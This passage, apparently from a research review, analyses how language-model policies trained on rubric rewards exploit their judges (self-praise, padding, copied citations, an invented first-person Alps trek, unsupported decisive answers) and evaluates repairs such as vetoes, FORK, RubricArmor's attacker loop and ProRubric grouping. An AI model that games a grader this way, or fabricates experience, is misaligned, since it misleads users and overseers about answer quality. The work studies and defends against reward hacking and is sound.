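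The full method also raised the score on MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of multi-turn conversations, from 37.4 to 40.3, and left IFEval, an older instruction-following benchmark, nearly unchanged (89.9 to 90.0). These results are respectable for RIFL as a whole, but they compare the final policy with the untrained model. Without scores for a policy trained without the two criteria, we can't tell what those criteria contributed. He and colleagues also don't report looking for a replacement exploit.

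### A veto on praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior on more open-ended tasks, including creative writing and empathetic conversation. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first stages, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories and wrote a defensive rubric, which they applied in all later stages.

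The defensive rubric targets praise for the user's question and praise for the response itself. Its instructions are much more specific than RIFL's. To detect praise for the question, the judge isolates the first sentence and checks whether it both refers to the question and praises it. "This is a great question" counts, while "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't. To detect self-praise, the judge looks for patterns such as a statement that "this response" is good, or a note or bold text that praises the response's structure or completeness.

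Any response with either habit gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. The published instructions for this filter are a prompt for a language model, which can still misread a response, although the paper calls the filter deterministic.

Huang and colleagues report that the defense stopped the reward spikes that had made further training useless, which let them train for longer. They give no training curves, no counts of either habit and no comparison run without the veto. They say they tested every set of rubrics before using it, but their published ablations concern the mix of tasks and the writing style.

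The final model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, compared with 65.3 before training. Its average on reasoning benchmarks barely changed (73.8 to 73.4). As with RIFL, these scores reflect the whole training process, so they are weak evidence for the defense itself. A zero reward plausibly stopped the policy from writing phrases the judge could easily recognize, but nobody has shown that this improved the answers.

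The disappearance of reward spikes is also weak evidence that no new exploits replaced the original ones. Huang and colleagues found the original exploits by looking for unusually high rewards, and an exploit that raises the reward slowly would be hard to find that way. They don't report any other search.

One of Huang and colleagues' own examples may be an exploit that the veto misses. The model was trained toward a plain, restrained narrative style, with a rubric that treats any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. Asked when in its life it felt most alive, the untrained model replies that it doesn't have such moments and offers to help the user reflect. The trained model describes its solo trek through the Swiss Alps, during which "my body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as a success, and some users may want that kind of story. But the experience is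 invented and the prose isn't plain. The veto can't catch these problems because the response contains no praise for the question or for the response itself.

### Why prohibitions are harder to list

A rubric writer can usually find the requirements in the prompt or a reference answer before training starts, but both teams wrote their prohibitions only after seeing the policy exploit the reward.

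Even then, a ban may cover only the version of the exploit its author saw. In the kindergarten example from RIFL, the policy wrote "I've made sure that all the jokes explicitly mention numbers between 1-10". The rules of Huang and colleagues, read literally, don't prohibit this sentence, because it doesn't call the response good and isn't a note or in bold. RIFL's ban on "weird artifacts" is broad enough to include it, but the judge has to decide what is weird. A broad ban is harder to get around than a narrow one, but it's also harder to apply and depends more on the quality of the judge.

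Automatically written rubrics can also present requirements as prohibitions. One prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate rubrics defines a pitfall as "common mistakes or omissions" and instructs the model to highlight things that answers often miss. A pitfall criterion may therefore forbid leaving something out, which is the same as requiring it. The pitfall criterion in the bicarbonate example is partly a requirement, since an answer that recommends the full dose can satisfy it by adding a warning.

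Prohibitions are also harder to check. A judge can confirm from one sentence that an answer mentions hemodilution, but it has to read the entire answer to confirm that it contains no padding or false claims. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models. The best candidate's verdicts correlated at 0.72 with the majority on whether an answer met a rubric criterion, but at only 0.53 on whether a given sentence was necessary. The correlation on factual correctness was 0.70, so not every kind of fault is as hard to judge as padding.

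A fixed ban works best for exploits that look much the same on every prompt, such as self-praise. An invented drug interaction is different each time, so banning it specifically would require a new criterion for almost every prompt. Yang and colleagues cite the effort of writing negative criteria as one reason to drop criteria at random instead.

### When other points outweigh the ban

In a weighted sum, a ban stops an exploit only if violating it lowers the score by more than the exploit raises it. Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria, an honest answer meets 6, and adding self-praise leads the judge to wrongly pass 3 more. A developer then adds a thirteenth criterion of the same weight that forbids self-praise. The honest answer now scores 7/13, or 0.54, and the self-praising one scores 9/13, or 0.69. Even if the judge detects every case of self-praise, the honest answer scores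 higher only if the new criterion weighs more than the three wrongly passed criteria combined. If the developer instead gives self-praise a negative weight, the penalty must exceed the same total.

A veto prevents this kind of compensation, but it still depends on the judge. Let *H* be the average reward of an honest answer, *E* the reward of an exploiting answer that the judge fails to catch, and *q* the probability that the judge catches it. If the judge never vetoes honest answers, the exploit earns less on average only when

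$$q>1-\frac{H}{E}$$

In the example, without the thirteenth criterion, *H* is 0.50 and *E* is 0.75, so the grader needs to catch only a little over a third of the cases. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models on questions about images, also uses a veto instead of a penalty. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria.

The all-or-nothing reward in RIFL requires the judge to catch a much larger share of self-praising answers. Suppose honest answers pass every criterion 5% of the time early in training, and self-praise raises this to 50%. The judge would have to catch more than 90% of the self-praising answers to make them score lower on average than honest ones. This could be why He and colleagues found a better judge so useful, although they didn't test this explanation.

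The chance of catching an exploit also depends on how blatant it is. If the judge catches nearly every "this is a perfect response" but only a tenth of milder self-praise, training will favor the milder kind. The LessWrong prediction is similar: a restricted system picks the strategy nearest to the banned one. Neither RIFL nor *Rubric Anchors* provides evidence on this, since neither measured subtler forms of self-praise.

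### A controlled test

Ryu and colleagues compared a reward with added criteria to an ordinary weighted sum, keeping the policy, data and judge the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical rubrics from *RubricHub*, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used, and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. As in those earlier runs, the model trained on the ordinary reward wrote long answers with many unnecessary or false statements.

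For one run, Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric. The first requires every part of an answer to be needed, with "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". The second requires every claim to be correct, with "nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident". They adapted the idea from Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, an earlier method whose developers had added general criteria after their policy began writing wordy preambles. In another run, Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of prohibitions already in the rubrics.

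They compared these repairs with their own method, FORK, which changes both how the judge looks for faults and how the reward combines them. FORK splits an answer into sentences and calculates its precision *P*, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It combines this with the ordinary rubric score *R* using a harmonic mean, which in the simplest version is

$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

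A high rubric score can't make up for very low precision. With *R* = 0.8 and *P* = 0.1, the reward is 0.18. The table shows results on the medical test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained policy to the untrained model.

| Medical run | Rubric score | Precision | Win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
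| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Higher weights on prohibitions | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK, judge asked directly which sentences are necessary | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Full FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding the two criteria shortened the answers by about 8% but did not undo most of the damage. The policy trained with them also satisfied fewer of the prohibitions already in the rubrics (34.0%) than the policy trained on the ordinary sum (37.2%) or the untrained model (40.4%). A version of FORK that gives slightly more weight to the rubric score satisfied 42.9%.

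The added criteria did somewhat better elsewhere, raising the win rate from 7.1% to 18.5% on HealthBench and from 38.6% to 42.5% on the science test set. Raising the weights of existing prohibitions had no consistent effect, and on HealthBench the win rate fell slightly, to 6.3%. Ryu and colleagues report one figure per method and no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. They also designed these baselines themselves, and a larger weight on the added criteria might have worked better.

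The strictness of the two criteria may be part of the problem. Almost any long answer contains at least one unnecessary sentence, so an accurate judge would fail nearly all long answers, and the criteria would hardly influence training. Grading sentence by sentence avoids this because cutting one padded sentence raises the reward slightly. Ryu and colleagues don't report how often responses met the two criteria, so this explanation remains untested.

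The harmonic mean seems to matter less than the other changes. When Ryu and colleagues replaced it with a simple average in FORK, precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%, but the answers covered less of the rubric, and the rubric score fell from 32.5 to 26.2. An average is a weighted sum, so a weighted sum can suppress padding if precision counts for half the reward and the judge grades each sentence.

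FORK could create its own exploits. The policy might pack several claims into one long sentence so that a false claim spoils only one unit. Ryu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but in the version where the judge decides directly which units are necessary, they tried larger units by splitting answers at line breaks instead of sentences. Answers grew to 5,775 characters, and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. FORK's 74.1% win rate on HealthBench makes a severe replacement exploit less likely. The rubric-free judge also favored FORK over the untrained model under a second set of instructions, but both checks relied on GPT-5.4.

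These results are consistent with RIFL's. Self-praise is easy to spot, and a policy that leaves it out loses only the points it got by fooling the judge, so a ban has to offset only those points. Padding is a side effect of how the policy earns points, because most of the rubric weight rewards answers for containing something. A ban on padding therefore has to offset the incentive from nearly every other criterion.

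Another experiment also suggests that negative criteria work better when the judge ties them to specific parts of an answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models on reasoning problems using only one type of criterion at a time. With only pitfall criteria, scoring individual steps led to an accuracy of 71.97%, which was 4.28 points higher than scoring the whole solution. Step scoring raised accuracy by 2.86 points with criteria that suggest what to do and by 2.89 with bonus criteria. Pitfall criteria led to the lowest accuracy of the three types when the judge scored whole solutions and the highest when it scored steps, although the types differed by only about a point in either case. The experiment measured accuracy on reasoning problems, so it doesn't show whether step-by-step grading would also stop a policy from exploiting a rubric.

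## Rewriting rubrics before and during training

A fixed ban can hardly describe faults that are specific to one prompt, so several methods from 2025 and 2026 use language models to rewrite each prompt's rubric separately. Some do this before training, using answers that the rubric grades badly or doesn't distinguish. Others do it during training, using the policy's own responses. Policies trained on the rewritten rubrics mostly scored higher than those trained on the originals, but few of the experiments ran long enough to test whether the repair lasts. In one experiment that did, quality still declined, but it did so later.

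### Why the highest-scoring answers matter most

A developer can't check a rubric against every possible answer, so it helps to know which grading errors do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in grading the best answers matter far more than errors in grading poor ones. They analyze an optimally trained policy, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it close to the initial model. A smaller β means stronger optimization. The trained policy's probability for each response is the initial model's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>, where *r* is the reward.

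Rank the untrained model's responses by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let *q*(*u*) be the true quality, on the same scale, of the response with reward *u*. The average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential weights high-reward responses most heavily, so with β at 0.1, responses that scored in the top tenth before training make up 63% of the trained policy's output. The table applies the formula to three rubrics. The untrained model's average quality is 0.50.

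| How the rubric ranks responses | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly throughout | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worse half in reverse order | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Getting the worse half backwards costs almost nothing. Getting the better half backwards produces the familiar rise and fall in quality as optimization continues.

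The exponential depends on a response's reward, not its quality, so a terrible answer with a top score does even more damage than a good answer ranked above an excellent one. A rubric has to separate excellent answers from good ones and keep exploits out of the top ranks. Zhang and colleagues work on the first problem.

One method scores a pool of answers from strong models with the current rubric and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 identifies how they differ and adds or refines criteria to capture the differences, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which required urgent imaging, such as a CT scan with contrast, to confirm the diagnosis.

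Qwen3-8B-Base was then trained, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. On medical prompts, the model won 21.7% of comparisons when trained on the initial rubrics. Refining the rubrics with one pair of answers from a weaker model barely raised the win rate (22.4%), while one pair from a stronger model raised it to 26.5% and four pairs from a varied set of strong models raised it to 34.4%. Training the model to imitate the stronger model's answers gave a win rate of 25.8%.

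GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so it may have rewarded its own preferences twice. The HealthBench scores rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. These scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

Even after refinement, the rubrics ranked only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers as GPT-4.1 did, counting ties as errors, up from 40.3% before. In longer medical and finance runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics kept their quality for much longer but eventually declined too.

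### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem, which is keeping exploits out of the top ranks. Its system, RubricArmor, searches for bad answers that earn a perfect score. One language model plays every role except the judge's, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

1. The model writes an initial rubric from the prompt.
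2. As the attacker, it writes a complete answer that should satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes what is wrong with the answer. If the judge finds an unmet criterion, the attacker can use that feedback to try again.
3. If the answer gets full marks, a quality checker that sees neither the rubric nor the score decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, the model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones.
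5. The judge grades the same answer with the revised rubric. The answer must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer must agree that the change is justified and leaves valid criteria intact.
6. The accepted rubric becomes the target of the next attack. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

In a simple example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The initial rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. RubricArmor adds a check on the location.

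The fifth step is a weak requirement because, with five equally weighted criteria, an attacking answer that fails one still scores 0.8, more than an honest answer that fails two.

Repairing rubrics worked better when the attacker wrote a bad answer containing specific faults than when it only described possible faults. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a rubric scores the better of two answers higher, averaged over nine test sets. This accuracy was 70.1% for the initial rubrics, 77.1% for those repaired using written bad answers, and 71.7% for those repaired using only descriptions of faults. On one test set, repairs based only on descriptions lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, possibly because some of the new criteria penalized valid answers.

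To test the effect on training, they generated rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts and trained three small models on them. The table gives two outside measures. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The HealthBench figures are averages over five aspects of quality on that benchmark's hard prompts.

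| Policy and measure | Untrained | Initial rubric | Method of Zhang and colleagues | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 |

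The repaired rubrics gave the best result in every row. The HealthBench gains are small, but they are encouraging because training used general prompts and none of the physicians' criteria.

However, these runs could hardly have shown whether repair prevents exploits. Three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 amount to fewer than 50 updates, whereas the unrepaired policy in the medical run from the Rubric Dropout experiments kept improving until about step 240. The policies trained on the initial rubrics were also still slightly better than the untrained models on all six measures, so there was no decline for repair to prevent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure an exploitation rate during training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

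### How often generated rubrics fail under attack

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say that the question can't be settled. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this attacking answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

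One task asks for a single, definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. On one criterion, Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. The attacking answer followed this reasoning and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

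Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks, and separately on 45 hard ones. They chose the hard tasks because at least two of three earlier models had written exploitable rubrics for them, which partly explains high failure rates on those tasks. They also repeated the hard tasks with three writers after adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence. The table shows the share of rubrics that the attacker exploited.

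| Rubric written by | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks | 45 hard tasks, stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% | |
| No one: one generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | | 64% | |
| No one: the certificate turned into a rubric | | 0% | |

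The stricter instruction lowered all three rates, but only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for three comparisons. Whether a rubric is exploited depends largely on chance, because the same model writes a different rubric each time. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that were exploited and some that were not.

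Qin and colleagues did not measure whether the stricter rubrics also rejected good answers, so some of the improvement under the stricter instruction could have come from rewarding refusals more broadly. They did test ordinary rubrics from three Claude models on 48 answerable tasks, and in all 144 cases the correct answer scored higher than both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. But the generic rubric passed the same kind of test, even though the attacker exploited it on 64% of the hard tasks, so passing shows only that a rubric isn't grossly overcautious.

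The failure rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. On the same rubrics, attacking answers and scores, Opus 5 found 33% of one set exploited, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 67% and GPT-5.6-sol found 76%. All three models used the same certificates, so they could share an error even where they agree.

On the hard tasks, the attacker exploited the tailored rubrics from seven of the eleven writers at least as often as the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide an attacker. From a criterion such as "report the score", the attacker learns exactly which unsupported claim to make. Tightening a rubric could therefore make it easier to exploit when the requirement itself is mistaken.

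An attacker that reads the rubric is a harsher test than ordinary sampling. On 18 of the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers per task without seeing the rubric. At least one answer was honest on 13 of these tasks, and an honest answer got the top score on all 13, counting one apparent tie. This doesn't show that the rubrics are safe for training, because the test involved only 90 answers, far fewer than a training run produces.

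### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Repairing a rubric before training relies on the attacker guessing what the policy will do. Rewriting it during training avoids that guess and is consistent with the theoretical argument for updating a proxy before the policy has changed much.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with human-written rubrics. At every training step, their method adds criteria for each prompt as follows:

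1. The current policy writes responses, and so does a control, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the control. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that a response is gaming the rubric.
3. It turns these differences into criteria with positive weights. A second prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
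4. The judge grades the policy's responses on the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.

One added criterion requires that a response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which addresses the padding seen in many rubric-trained policies. Others forbid switching languages partway through a response, though the instructions to o3-mini already listed this as a trick to watch for.

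The new criteria don't consistently discourage padding. For a chemistry prompt about an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal, o3-mini added 13 criteria worth 43 points in total. One of them, worth 3 points, rewards conciseness. Most of the others reward more content, such as purification steps, reaction monitoring and advice on scaling up.

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on how far the rubric can misdirect training:

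$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}}\lvert w_k\rvert$$

The left side is the difference between the update the true reward would produce and the one the rubric produces. The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters θ. The sum is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding one of them lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights and that the judge grades them correctly. It also gives no reason to expect that a criterion from o3-mini is one of the missing ones.

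They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and, separately, on expert science and mathematics prompts. The table compares the human rubric alone with the same rubric plus either a fixed set of general criteria or the online criteria, with the previous policy as control. Arena-Hard is another benchmark of pairwise comparisons, and GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. For the expert prompts, a judge without a rubric compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's in both orders, and a win counted only if the policy won in both.

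| Measure | Untrained | Human rubric | With fixed general criteria | With online criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| Expert prompts, rubric-free win rate | 31.9 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 56.5 |
| GPQA accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 38.1 |

Online criteria beat the human rubric on every measure. But their 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after controlling for length, and the fixed criteria do almost as well by that measure. Using the untrained model as the control gave a slightly better length-controlled rate of 31.5. Longer answers seem to explain much of the AlpacaEval gain, although the improvement on GPQA can't come from a judge favoring longer answers.

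Rezaei and colleagues didn't track how often the policy exploited the rubric. Their algorithm also starts a new list of extra criteria at every step, so a ban written for a prompt on the first pass through the data may be missing on the next.

*DynamicRubric*, a method from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, trains the model that writes the rubric along with the policy. It rewards the writer for criteria on which the policy's current responses differ. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) notes that this reward alone could favor superficial distinctions, because it would be the same if every verdict were reversed. The method therefore also checks whether the criteria reproduce a known ranking of other answers. Policies trained this way with an 8-billion-parameter writer did better on open-ended tasks than policies trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter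 model. Writers updated along with the policy also gave better results than outdated ones. As with the online criteria, the comparison measures overall quality and doesn't show which exploits disappeared.

### Fewer exploits or only different ones

None of these studies counts the exploits left after each round of repair or measures how hard they are to find. The indirect evidence suggests that repairs make exploits rarer or harder to find, but it gives little reason to think that repeated repair eventually removes them all.

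RubricArmor comes closest to tracking successive rounds of attack and repair. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues raised the maximum number of rounds from 0 to 8, the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of answers rose quickly and then leveled off. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark. The researchers conclude that fewer attacks succeed in later rounds, but they don't publish the counts. A round can also end without a change because the reviewer rejected the repair, or because the attacker ran out of ideas while exploits remained.

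The loop may also reopen old gaps. The model receives its earlier repairs when it revises a rubric, but the judge regrades only the latest attacking answer. A later rewording could therefore let an earlier attack score full marks again without anyone noticing. In the example about Paris, a check on the continent wouldn't stop a policy from placing the city on the Rhine. The model is supposed to cover similar faults, but nobody tested how far its repairs generalize. A useful experiment would keep the rubric from every round, give the same attacker a fixed number of attempts at each, and retest all the earlier attacks.

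The results of Qin and colleagues are some evidence against the idea that blocking one exploit always leaves another that works just as well. Their attacker wrote new answers for the stricter rubrics, so it could switch exploits, yet it succeeded less often with all three writers. It never succeeded against the rubrics made from certificates, but that result is weaker than it looks because the same certificates also determined which answers counted as violations.

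The best evidence from training itself comes from Zhang and colleagues' long runs. More refinement delayed the decline, which fits Karpathy's guess that a few rounds of patching would make exploits harder to find. The eventual decline shows that the policy still found some, but Zhang and colleagues didn't examine whether these were old or new.

Rewriting a rubric during training can also let an exploit return after a ban has worked. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research assistant with rubrics that change at every step. Their rubric writer can add criteria against exploits it detects, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. To keep the rubrics short, the system deletes added criteria on which all the responses score the same, including any ban that every response now obeys. The policy can then copy text again without losing reward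 until the rubric writer detects the copying and restores the ban.

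## Same criteria, different aggregation: a clinical consultation experiment

A parent writes to a medical chatbot, "My baby has a fever." The urgency depends on facts the message leaves out, such as the baby's age. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on a weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both physician-written criteria that apply. The first, mentioned earlier, is that a referral to emergency care must not get lost in wordy text. The second is that the model must either find out what it needs to know or explain what to do in the likely scenarios. Another policy, trained on a rewritten and grouped version of the same rubrics, replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

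Such uncertain cases are common in HealthBench. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) examined 453 conversations about emergency referrals. Physicians had classified each by majority: 139 as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies, and 180 as dependent on the circumstances.

One pair of answers is weak evidence, but the experiment it comes from, published in September 2026, comes closest to comparing the repairs directly. It changes the weights, the wording and the aggregation rule in separate training runs that start from the same model and prompts.

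### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical rubrics from *RubricHub*, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. They ran almost every condition with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the policies on HealthBench in two ways.

Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that rubric training optimizes and most papers report. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations and mostly concern whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. The policy trained on neither set, so the two scores differ mainly in what they measure. Appropriateness also depends on far fewer verdicts. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, each overview had about ten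 conversation-specific criteria and fewer than two consensus criteria on average.

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal with rubric-free judges.

In a separate set of runs with a check every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Rubric scores can keep rising for much longer, as they did in Yang and colleagues' medical run, so a developer who watches only those scores could notice the problem too late.

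### Changing the weights or the length

The first set of repairs kept the weighted sum. The table gives averages over three seeds, apart from the untrained model.

| Medical run | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Reweighted by hand | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
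| Weak KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Fan and colleagues treat weighting and aggregation as separate levels of a reward. The reweighted run changed only the weights, and it did not help. It used the scheme described earlier, which tripled the weight of critical criteria (13.5% of all criteria), dropped formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%), and penalized needless tests (2.6%).

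The new weights may still have left too much reward on easy content. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% of the positive weight to about 38%, leaving 62% on everything else. The penalty for needless tests was also small, at −1, while the quoted criteria in the one training rubric that the paper reproduces weigh between 7 and 10. The result is therefore evidence against one sensible-looking reweighting by hand, but other weights might have worked.

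Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. So cutting off long answers isn't enough to make them more appropriate, although the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for drifting from the untrained model. The strong penalty (β = 0.04) preserved most of the appropriateness, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points instead of 5.5. This is a weak success at best, since a repaired policy should also have learned something.

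The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate high-scoring answers released with the rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, which they take as evidence that the training data isn't the problem. But according to Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrote those answers, so this run shows what a small model gains from copying a much stronger one and gives little evidence about whether the rubrics are sound.

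### Grouping criteria that belong together

The researchers blame compensation for the fall in appropriateness. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, raises the same objection to average scores, and gives an answer no credit until it meets a minimum number of criteria. ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, groups the criteria instead:

1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, which roughly follow the stages of a consultation.
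2. It rewrites each group as a paragraph about what a good answer achieves.
3. It ends the paragraph with a failure clause, a condition under which the group fails whatever else the answer contains.
4. Each group gets the combined weight of its criteria.
5. During training, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

The car-accident rubric with 32 criteria and a total weight of 233 becomes four groups:

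| Group | Weight | The group fails if the answer... |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | omits urgent evaluation or the advice not to eat or drink, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations, omits referred pain as a link between the two regions, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | doesn't outline the examination and tests, or omits CT scans of both regions |
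| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon, or ends without a summary of the key safety message |

Passing some groups can still make up for failing another. An answer that never recommends urgent care can earn 174 of the 233 points, or 0.75, by passing the other three groups. The failure clauses in this example also mostly penalize omissions. None penalizes an answer for burying the referral under pages of other advice, which was the problem in the fever case.

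ProRubric can also change a rubric's content, because it instructs DeepSeek to resolve contradictions between criteria and state the correct position. One variant tests aggregation more cleanly because it uses the same groups but keeps every criterion word for word, with an instruction that all of them must hold.

### How grouping changes the incentive

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that a response meets criterion *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* the weight of that criterion. With positive weights, a weighted sum raises the expected reward at a constant rate as *p<sub>i</sub>* increases:

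$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Now suppose that all the criteria in group *k* must hold, and that the policy meets each one independently of the others. If *W<sub>k</sub>* is the group's total weight, the rate for a criterion in that group becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{\substack{j\in k\\ j\ne i}}p_j$$

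Under grouping, improving on a criterion raises the expected reward more when the policy already tends to meet the rest of the group. Suppose a group holds 20% of the weight and has four equally weighted criteria. The policy meets three easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one, such as the right triage decision, 30% of the time. Under the weighted sum, a gain of ten percentage points on any of the four adds 0.005 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same gain adds about 0.015 on the hard criterion, three times the roughly 0.005 it adds on an easy one.

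The formula also predicts a weak signal for a policy that is bad at everything. If a group has eight criteria and the policy meets each one half the time, improving on one criterion raises the reward by only a sixteenth as much as it would under a weighted sum.

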